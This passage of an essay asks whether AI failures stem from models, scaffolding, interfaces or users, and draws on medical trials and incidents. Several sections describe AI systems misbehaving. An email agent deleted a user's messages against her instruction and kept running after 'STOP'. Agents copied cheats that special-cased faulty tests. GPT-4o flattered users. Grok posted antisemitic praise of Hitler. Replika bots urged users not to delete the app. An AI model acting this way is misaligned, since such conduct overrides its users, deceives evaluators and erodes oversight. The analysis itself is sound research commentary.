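On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement later posted on Grok's account and quoted by the news site The Post Millennial, xAI said the fault began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot introduced outdated instructions. xAI said the update was active for 16 hours, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

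xAI said the outdated code also made Grok susceptible to what users had already posted on X, including extremist views (quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). If this account is right, Grok's posts resulted from a combination of the old instructions, which changed how it used the conversation around it, and hateful content in that conversation.

xAI's statement is first-hand, but it comes from a company with a reason to protect its model's reputation, and outsiders could not inspect the code. The timing fits, since the posts appeared within a day of the update. However, xAI had changed Grok's instructions only days earlier. Over the July 4 weekend, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports, it told the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Two changes so close together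 are hard to separate from outside.

"Independent of the underlying language model" is plausible if it means that nobody changed the weights that week. But the weights still contributed, because they determined how the model responded to the new input. Czopek concludes that Grok's training likely played a role as well.

A better model would probably have refused here, because praise for Hitler, unlike a phishing email, can be recognised as harmful from the words alone. xAI could have measured the model's share of the blame by giving the same instructions and posts to other models. But sending outdated instructions is unsafe even with a better model. If a hospital's update had brought back an old limit on a drug's dose, the text might have looked ordinary, and a careful model could have followed it.

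### The agent that lost its instruction

In the Grok incident, somebody added text to the model's input, but software can also remove text from it. Every model has a limit on how much it can take in at once. When a session approaches that limit, the software typically asks a model to summarise the session and continues from the summary, a step developers call *compaction*. In the notation above, a summary *C(H)* replaces the record *H*, so the next response is *M(C(H) ⊕ u)*. The summaries that Wang and colleagues studied were on average 182 times shorter than the sessions they replaced.

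In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent to a personal inbox through OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Yue asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was gone afterwards.

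A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what was going on, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident register, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

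Yue made this diagnosis but did not consider it complete. In a follow-up quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue mentions having removed the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files beforehand and perhaps having missed one. A lost instruction would explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued. Yue had given a new order by 6:01. Either the software did not pass it to the model while the commands were running, which would be a fault in the scaffolding, or the model received it and continued. The screenshot does not show which happened.

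Wang and colleagues re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and an inbox of 460 emails. They ran the agent 20 times until compaction and then continued from each of the 20 summaries with five different prompts, such as "Keep going." None of the prompts authorised the agent to delete anything. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations.

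The instruction survived in only 5 of the 20 summaries. Of the 75 continuations without it, 28 included deletions, compared with 2 of the 25 that still had it. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of continuations with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The model is partly responsible for these 13 cases, because it had the instruction and did not follow it. The summary may also have contributed. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional email and spam.

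Even a better model cannot follow a private rule that is missing from its input. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on two kinds of rules. Some were private to the organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a spending limit of 100 dollars, and others were general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. No model broke a rule while the rule was in view, but after compaction, models broke rules in 30% of runs. The rate rose from 0 to 50% for the organisation's own rules but by only 6 percentage points for the general norms, presumably because training had already taught the models to respect them.

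The rule's location also mattered. In a smaller test with three models, Chen put the same rules in different parts of the input. After compaction, violations rose by 50 points when a user had stated the rule, 45 when it was in stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool. They did not rise when the rule was in the standing instructions, which the software did not summarise.

The objection regains some force because a model also writes the summary. Chen had three models summarise for one another. One of them, GLM-5.1, broke the organisation's rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. GLM-5.1 had seemed more compliant than the others largely because its summaries retained the rules.

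Models differ widely in how well they keep instructions when they summarise their earlier context. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating. Summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules each, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the gap may reflect how often each model had to summarise, because a rule missing from one summary rarely returns in the next. Averaged over the models, the first summary of a run lacked 0.92 rules and the tenth lacked 1.93.

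Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which people had given a total of 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its files what it was building, but it cannot work out that it was supposed to wait.

A more cautious model might have asked before deleting anything, even without being told to, and this would probably have saved Yue's emails. But users disagree about how often an agent should ask. Wang and colleagues' test instructions include both "just do them" and "wait for my go-ahead". A model that asks by default is safer for deletions but annoying in other tasks, and it still can't recover the specific rule its user gave.

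Changes to the scaffolding address the loss more directly. Wang and colleagues had a small second model record lasting instructions as users gave them, and the software attached this list to every summary. In their three main test settings, more than 90% of instructions then survived, compared with 1% to 12% under ordinary summaries. The delete tool in the re-created inbox did not wait for the user's approval. Adding that check would be even simpler than keeping a list, and it would work whatever the model remembered.

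But lost rules do not explain all misconduct in long sessions. In the runs that Salle and colleagues examined, agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, when the rules against it were still in their input.

### Agents that copy a cheat

Other agents can make a model less likely to follow an explicit instruction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still pass by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected. Agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna did this in 7% of cases when working alone.

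Vaid then put agents in teams. Every agent had the same weights and the same rule against cheating. Each team shared a file that listed the code teammates had submitted in the previous round and marked each piece "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, affected behaviour even before anyone had cheated. When single agents received this sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty file and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

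Seeing an accepted cheat might lead an agent to cheat by suggesting that the people in charge tolerate it, or by supplying a method that works. Vaid found support for both explanations. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, while leaving the cheat itself unchanged, cut copying from 96% to 68%. Apparent permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat without it. Rejecting a bad example does much less than keeping it out of the input. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the file also cheated.

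Timing matters for warnings too. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the file did not mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did.

The effect depended heavily on what was still in the input. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a new problem with an empty file, and the first problem was still in the conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If the experience had altered the model itself, starting a new conversation would not have removed most of the difference.

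The experiments were narrow. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and language models made the final judgement on what counted as cheating. The rate of cheating also depended heavily on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, it reached 30% on one problem after three rounds, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

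The objection about better models is strongest here, because the agents had everything they needed to act well. Their instructions included the rule, and they could see that the test was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Choosing that model would have stopped the spread of cheating in this experiment without changing the shared file. However, 84 cases without a failure are roughly compatible with a true cheating rate of up to 3.5%, so a very large team might still produce a few cheats.

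It is less certain that the same choice would work elsewhere. Vaid notes that in another set of experiments, Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two results involve different model versions and tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but they make it risky to call one company's models resistant in general. Tests of single agents can also mislead a buyer about which model is better. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 cheated less often than the newer gpt-5.6-terra when the file contained no accepted cheat (9% of cases against 17%), but more often when it contained one (86% against 58%).

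## How the interface and the user change the result

In most of the scaffolding experiments, researchers or their software supplied every message to the model. In ordinary use, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply, and the interface influences both decisions.

### What to do, how to do it, and whether it was done

The design researcher Donald Norman described two gaps people must cross when they use a machine. The *gulf of execution* is the difficulty of working out how to make the machine produce a certain result. The *gulf of evaluation* is the difficulty of telling what state the machine is in. Someone who wants to delete a word from a document has to find the right keys and then see whether the word has gone.

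Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, adapt this picture to AI. With ordinary software, the user chooses each operation. With a language model, the user describes an outcome and the AI works out the operations, so there are more points where what the AI does can differ from what the user wants. Terry and colleagues identify three. In their example, a user asks a coding assistant to write a TODO app, which keeps a list of tasks. The request leaves open the programming language, the devices the app should run on and almost all of its features.

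| Point | What the user and the AI need to settle | In the TODO example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What to do | The assistant replies that it will write an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets the user add and delete tasks |
| Process | How to do it | The assistant describes the code libraries and coding style it will use |
| Evaluation | Whether it was done | The user runs the app in a protected environment and reads the comments in the code |

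Specification corresponds most closely to Norman's gulf of execution, and evaluation to the gulf of evaluation. Process involves both gulfs, because a user may want to steer the work and also inspect it afterwards to judge the result. In the flight-booking case, the traveller and the assistant agreed on what to do but not on how to pay, and the traveller could not tell this from the confirmation.

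A coding assistant can reasonably write an app at once and let the user correct it, because settling everything in advance would be tedious and a bad draft does little harm. But Terry and colleagues want users to be able to confirm the specification first when an action is expensive, affects safety or cannot be undone. By that standard, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails needed a confirmation step, however good its model was.

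Terry and colleagues also distinguish between helping users verify an output and helping them understand it, which is harder. For example, a beginner can verify that the TODO app adds tasks by running it, without understanding the code. But that test would not show whether strangers can read the stored tasks.

They leave malicious and deceptive AI outside their scope, which is a serious gap if the framework is to serve as a general account of alignment. In the TODO example, the assistant itself describes what it will build and how, and a model that meant to mislead the user could make both descriptions sound reassuring. Running the app is a better safeguard because it does not depend on those descriptions, though a program can behave well in a short trial and badly later.

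Terry and colleagues write that developers can narrow each gulf by improving either the model or the interaction, so their framework does not place alignment in the interface alone. Early large language models followed instructions poorly, and further training was one of the more effective remedies. Terry and colleagues also suspect that no design could fully close the three gulfs for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because people may be unable to verify work beyond their own expertise, which also worries adherents of the model view.

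### How people lost the right answer

The most detailed evidence on how users interact with a model comes from a medical trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues had three doctors write ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

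The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and listed the conditions that had led them to it. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Compared with these users, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and did about as well at choosing the course of action.

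Choosing the right course of action probably matters more to a patient than naming the illness, which a doctor can do. The models had no detectable effect on how often people chose correctly. Across all four groups, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows where the right answers disappeared. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named at least one:

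| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, performance fell by about 26 percentage points between the scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's final answer. Command R+ did worst alone and best with users, but the margin of error in the last column is about 6 points either way, so that reversal could be due to chance.

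To find out what went wrong when users gave information to the models, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care, and its advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

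Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. Part of the loss may come from the task, since someone who has already decided to go to hospital has little reason to write down every possible cause.

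Tests without real users would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they struggled with different scenarios. Bean and colleagues thus measured a real example of the gap that Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrated with two imaginary clinics.

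The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are several generations old as of December 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit. Of the two losses, the one caused by users leaving out information is more likely to shrink as models improve, because a better model can ask for what is missing.

### Whose job it is to ask

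Adam Mahdi, whose Oxford laboratory ran the trial, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This places the failure in the interaction between the model and the user. Someone who thinks alignment belongs to the model can answer that drawing out missing facts is itself an ability, and that these models lacked it. Doctors interview their patients because patients often do not know which symptoms matter, and few people would excuse a doctor who waited for the patient to mention them.

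*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, concludes that products such as ChatGPT Health will have to get much better at asking patients about things they may not realise are relevant.

One way to test the reply is to change only the model. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) does this with a benchmark built from the records of 4,041 emergency department visits. One model plays the clinician and sees what a nurse would know at the start, such as the main complaint and the first measurements. A second model plays the patient and may reveal only facts from the record. The researchers kept the patient model fixed and compared what different clinician models asked and found out. In a separate test, they gave models identical finished conversations and asked how urgent each case was.

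Models that were good at one task were not consistently good at the other. Asking questions therefore looks like a skill that varies between models and that medical knowledge does not guarantee. But the patients were simulated, and simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in Bean and colleagues' trial. A model that questions a cooperative simulated patient well may do worse with a real one who is frightened or gives very short answers.

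Another way is to keep the model and change its instructions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) did this in a Google study of 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own real symptoms. All talked to the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, under one of five sets of instructions. One set let the user guide the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four made the model ask questions before it settled on a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as accurate if it contained the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a health professional.

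The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the ordinary chat. The two that followed the standard topics medical students learn to ask about had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 72.1% for the two that let the model choose its own questions. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Gemini 2.0 Flash could therefore already conduct a useful interview, but it did not do so reliably in the ordinary chat. Interviewing was part of the model's reachable behaviour, and changing the scaffolding was enough to bring it out. This is evidence that a lack of ability does not explain all of the loss on the way in. The reply is still partly right. By Christiano's definition, an aligned assistant would try to ask, since most people with worrying symptoms presumably want it to. A developer can produce this habit through training or through a paragraph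 of instructions, and the patient has no reason to care which.

A script can also make up for a model that chooses its questions badly, but it can't do much if the model forgets or misreads the answers.

Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list of diagnoses, so their result concerns how well the AI gets information from users. They didn't score what people concluded from the list or did next. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those reports were probably mistaken. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also far behind the best models of late 2026, which may ask more questions without prompting.

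Asking the user more questions can make the result worse. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as planning a trip or choosing an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant made its recommendation, and the other half received a recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which contained a planted error that broke a requirement stated in the person's instructions.

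People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock fitted within a week, and the assistant can ask whether they would rather fit it themselves or have someone else do it. A recommendation that follows the user's answer makes the assistant look attentive even if it misses the deadline.

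The recommendations that followed questions also matched people's preferences better, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more personal answer. The combined effect still matters to designers, because good questions normally lead to more personal answers. In the two-clinic example, the assistant that asks about allergies first should give better advice, but its patients may check that advice less carefully.

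People were not good at catching errors to begin with. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues planted an error in each of two recommendations. Six people noticed that one recommendation broke a requirement, and one person noticed that the other contained a factual error, even though users could open a source that contradicted it.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

People need to judge how far to rely on the advice an AI gives them. A German trial from March 2024 isolated this step, because its 600 participants never typed anything to an AI. Each read a real patient's own written description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice that the researchers had obtained in advance from either ChatGPT or Ada, a structured symptom checker, and chose again.

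The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice and was essentially unchanged with ChatGPT's (54.8% to 54.2%). Ada helped mainly with mild cases. Among people whose case needed only self-care, correct choices rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada and fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT, whose advice seems to have led some people to choose a doctor's visit they did not need.

The two products differed in what they advised as well as in how they presented it, so Ada's structure alone may not explain the difference in results. The participants did not go through Ada's questions themselves, so any benefit from the questions had to come through a better report. In separate interviews with 24 people, some liked Ada's estimates of how common a condition was among people with similar symptoms, such as "4 out of 100", and missed them in ChatGPT's replies. Such estimates give users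 some basis for choosing among several suggestions, a task that participants in Bean and colleagues' trial did little better than chance.

Doctors also have trouble telling good advice from bad, even though they know far more about medicine than these participants did. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a tool that searches medical texts and cites passages for its answers, and rated whether each passage supported the answer. After that, they could change their own answers. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, one of the models in Vishwarupe and colleagues' scaffold test.

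Correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To see how much of the possible benefit the physicians obtained, consider the 736 decisions they made. They were right alone in 521. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and in 48 the physician was right and CORA was wrong. From these counts one can work out how other ways of using the tool would have scored:

| Way of using CORA | Calculation | Correct |
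|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 521 / 736 | 70.8% |
| What the physicians did | 608 / 736 | 82.6% |
| Accept every answer | (521 + 171 − 48) / 736 | 87.5% |
| Accept its answer only when it is right | (521 + 171) / 736 | 94.0% |

The last row shows perfectly calibrated reliance. The physicians fell short of it, adopting CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it would have corrected them and keeping their own in 64.6% of the cases where CORA's would have misled them. They would have scored higher on these questions by accepting all of CORA's answers. That is a poor argument for doing so in a clinic, where some errors are much worse than others and the tool may be less accurate than it was on exam questions.

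Their judgement of the citations made a large difference:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians have good reason to trust an answer more when a source seems to support it. When most of the physicians rating a question thought that a citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But this signal failed when CORA was wrong and looked well supported, which can happen when a passage concerns the right disease and drug but lacks the fact that would settle the question.

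The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The study also cannot show that citations caused physicians to defer to CORA, because Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have rated the citations more generously. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may come from a second look at the question.

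Responsibility is hard to divide here because the model gave the wrong answer, the search software found the passages, and the screen presented them in a way that made the answer look sound. Chanda and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that such tools could warn users when a search has found little, show whether a passage proves the answer or is merely on the same subject, and require a check before anyone changes an answer. A better model would make fewer errors, which would raise the average score under almost any interface. However, the remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to catch, and users who seldom see an error may stop looking for them. A single session cannot measure that change.

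Researchers had seen people with an AI do worse than the AI alone well before this. Bean and colleagues cite two such studies. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it. In the other, physicians with a language model did only slightly better than physicians without one. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of humans and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, though that average covered many kinds of task and mostly older AI systems. In 2026, Chanda and colleagues found the same pattern among physicians using a tool that showed its sources.

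People can still gain from AI even if they don't match the better of the two, which is a demanding standard. The physicians improved a great deal on their unaided answers, and less experienced medical students also benefited. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, found that those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, compared with none of the others.

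Medical students may know enough to recognise a good suggestion, which members of the public in Bean and colleagues' trial often failed to do. The tasks and models also differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it is real, the same model could help a student but be of little use to a patient, and no improvement in the model's score when tested alone would show which of them it helps.

### What the benchmarks leave out

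Developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, so what benchmarks measure affects what developers improve. Vishwarupe and colleagues turned Terry and colleagues' three points into scoring questions, added five more, and applied them to 16 well-known benchmarks. Two coders from outside the research team read each benchmark's published description. On each question, they scored the benchmark 0 if it didn't address the matter, 1 if it touched on it and 2 if it explicitly measured it.

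All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on helping a user check an answer. On letting a user steer how the model works, 15 scored 0 and τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a set of policies, scored 1. More benchmarks dealt with unclear requests, and one of them, Rifts, scored 2 because it measures whether a model asks for clarification when it should.

Several of the benchmarks include tools for checking answers, such as checklists and AI judges. The coders did not count these tools, because they help the people running the test and not the person who asked the question. The coders also gave no credit when a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, because these benchmarks do not measure whether the reasoning helps a user find a mistake.

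Vishwarupe and colleagues took their questions from the study of interfaces, which could have biased them toward finding interfaces neglected. They concede that the questions are not neutral, but argue that a list drawn from another tradition would add to their findings without overturning them. This seems right on the narrow point of whether a benchmark gives credit for helping users check answers, because that does not depend on who asks. The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limit. The researchers picked influential ones that bore on their argument, so the audit does not show that no benchmark gives credit for this help. Models may also help users check answers even when the benchmark that tests them scores 0 in the audit.

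Adding points for citations or statements of confidence would be an easy remedy but could be harmful. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were most likely to give up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, and a benchmark that rewarded the appearance of support could make this more common. Zhu and colleagues include a test of how well a model explains an urgency decision to the patient. This is closer to what users need, but a clear explanation can also make a wrong decision persuasive. A more direct test would be to plant errors in some answers, as Zheng and colleagues did, and count how many errors real users catch and how many correct answers they reject.

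## How users and models change each other over time

A test with planted errors measures how well people check an AI's answers on one occasion, but someone who uses the same assistant for months develops habits, such as skipping the check after a long run of good answers. Users also change the model, because developers use people's ratings of past answers to train new versions. A series of exchanges can therefore go wrong even though the user was happy with each one.

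### Rewarding one answer or a whole history

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that the usual way of training models on human preferences overlooks this. In simplified notation, its aim is to

*maximise E[ r(x, y) ]*

Here *x* is an input, such as a user's question, and *y* is the model's output. The score *r* estimates how highly people would rate that output, and *E* is the average over a fixed collection of inputs and the model's possible outputs. The formula includes people only as a source of ratings.

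Chen and colleagues propose rewarding a whole history of joint actions instead:

*maximise E[ r(x₁, h₁, a₁; τ₁) + r(x₂, h₂, a₂; τ₂) + … + r(xₙ, hₙ, aₙ; τₙ) ]*

The subscripts number the steps from 1 to *n*. At each step, *x* is the observable situation, *h* is what the human does, *a* is what the AI does, and *τ* is everything that happened before. The score *r* now applies to the two actions together, given that history, and *E* is the average over all histories possible with this AI. The inputs are fixed in advance in the first formula, but in the second, the AI's action at one step can change what the human does at the next, and the AI's score includes the effects of that change, good or bad.

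Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for one piece of code and then another. Working code is worth 10 points to the developer, and checking it subtracts 2. Faulty code is worth nothing if the developer catches the fault and loses 30 points if the developer misses it. The first piece works, but the second has a one-in-five chance of a fault. The assistant can deliver the first piece without comment, or say that it is unsure about one line and suggest a test. Suppose also that a developer who gets the code without comment falls into the habit of using it unchecked, while one who runs the test checks the second piece too.

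| First reply | Step 1 | Step 2, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without comment | 10 | Unchecked: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 | 12 |
| Code with a warning and a test | 10 − 2 = 8 | Checked: 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 | 14 |

After the first step, the developer would reasonably rate the reply without the warning more highly, because the code worked and took less effort. A model trained on ratings of single replies would therefore learn to leave out the warning, even though including it gives a better total.

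A better model could remove this conflict. If the second piece had a fault only one time in twenty, the reply without comment would score 18 and the warning 15.5. Not checking would then be sensible and would no longer count as over-reliance. The warning would score higher again only if a missed fault took more than 80 points off the total.

The example also assumes that a warning makes people more careful. Chen and colleagues suggest that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification may improve long-run results even when users like it less at the time. But in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered clarifying questions were happier with the assistant and checked its recommendations less. Developers would therefore have to measure which behaviour improves a history of interactions.

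A user can rate a reply in seconds, but a long history of interaction is difficult to judge. Someone has to find out whether months of work with an assistant produced code that people can maintain, and whether the user still supervised the assistant properly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data on human interaction are expensive to collect. They leave open whether to score these histories by asking users or by watching how they work.

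### Preferences that the AI helped to form

The developer in the example wants the same thing at both steps, but Kirk and colleagues doubt that a user's goals stay the same over a long relationship with an AI. They argue that the relationship can change both what the user wants and how the user judges whether the AI has delivered it, which makes alignment a "non-stationary target". They write that alignment research has usually assumed that people's goals are stable, defined in advance and independent of the AI.

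A user might ask an assistant to correct the spelling in messages to friends. The assistant might also offer to improve the wording, and if the friends reply warmly, the user may after six months want it to compose every message. The assistant would then be doing what the user currently wants, even though the user originally wanted it only to correct the messages. Christiano defines alignment by whether an AI is trying to do what a person wants, but his definition does not specify when the person has to want it.

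Kirk and colleagues expect such effects to grow as AI becomes more personalised and takes on more tasks. An assistant that remembers a user is harder to replace, and one that runs part of the user's life gives them more reasons to depend on it. They call it *social reward hacking* when an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that earns short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harms the user's long-term well-being. Neither the AI nor the user has to intend this. Attachment can also make a system hard to switch off. Chatbots from the companion app Replika have tried to talk users out of deleting the app, but Kirk and colleagues note that strong feelings can deter users without any such attempt.

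Even a user whose goals never change may have to choose between present and future interests. Chen and colleagues' formula counts every step equally, but in the coding example the warning is better only if the developer gives the second step more than half the weight of the first. Kirk and colleagues ask how an AI should weigh present against future interests but do not propose fixed weights. They mention deliberate friction as one option, which makes help slightly harder to get so that people keep their skills.

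Their argument rests on psychology, earlier research on computers and individual stories, and they concede that few empirical studies have examined the problem. The argument gives good reason to look for these effects, but it does not show how common they are.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

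OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

OpenAI has not published the weight of each signal, but invented figures show how an added signal can reverse the outcome. Suppose a candid reply scores 6 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total score, the candid reply wins by 5.9 to 4.5. If it makes up 60%, the flattering reply wins by 6.0 to 5.6. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding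 sycophancy in check. Besides the added signal, these included changes to memory and to how recent the data were, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update before release generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it largely because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. Users' approval had helped teach the model to flatter, and then it helped persuade OpenAI to release it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

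By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. Willison (2025) compares leaked copies of the two versions. The old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee initially blamed the old instructions, but the company later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause. The update had included new weights as well as new instructions (Interconnects newsletter). On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

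Changing the instructions was quicker than replacing the model, and OpenAI said it mitigated much of the harm. The company still withdrew the model, which is some evidence for the view that alignment belongs to the model. But OpenAI published no measurement of how sycophantic the model remained under the new instructions, and it started replacing the model less than a day after changing them. An older, better-tested model was available, so going back to it was the cautious choice whether or not better instructions would have worked. The Grok case in July 2025 was nearly the reverse, since xAI blamed instructions and said the underlying model was not at fault.

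Neither repair changed the process that caused the fault, so training on the same feedback buttons could have produced the same habit in a later update. OpenAI therefore said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over a model's behaviour even if trial users liked the model. The fault was in the weights, but preventing it from recurring required OpenAI to change how it used its users' approval.

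### Evidence from long-term use

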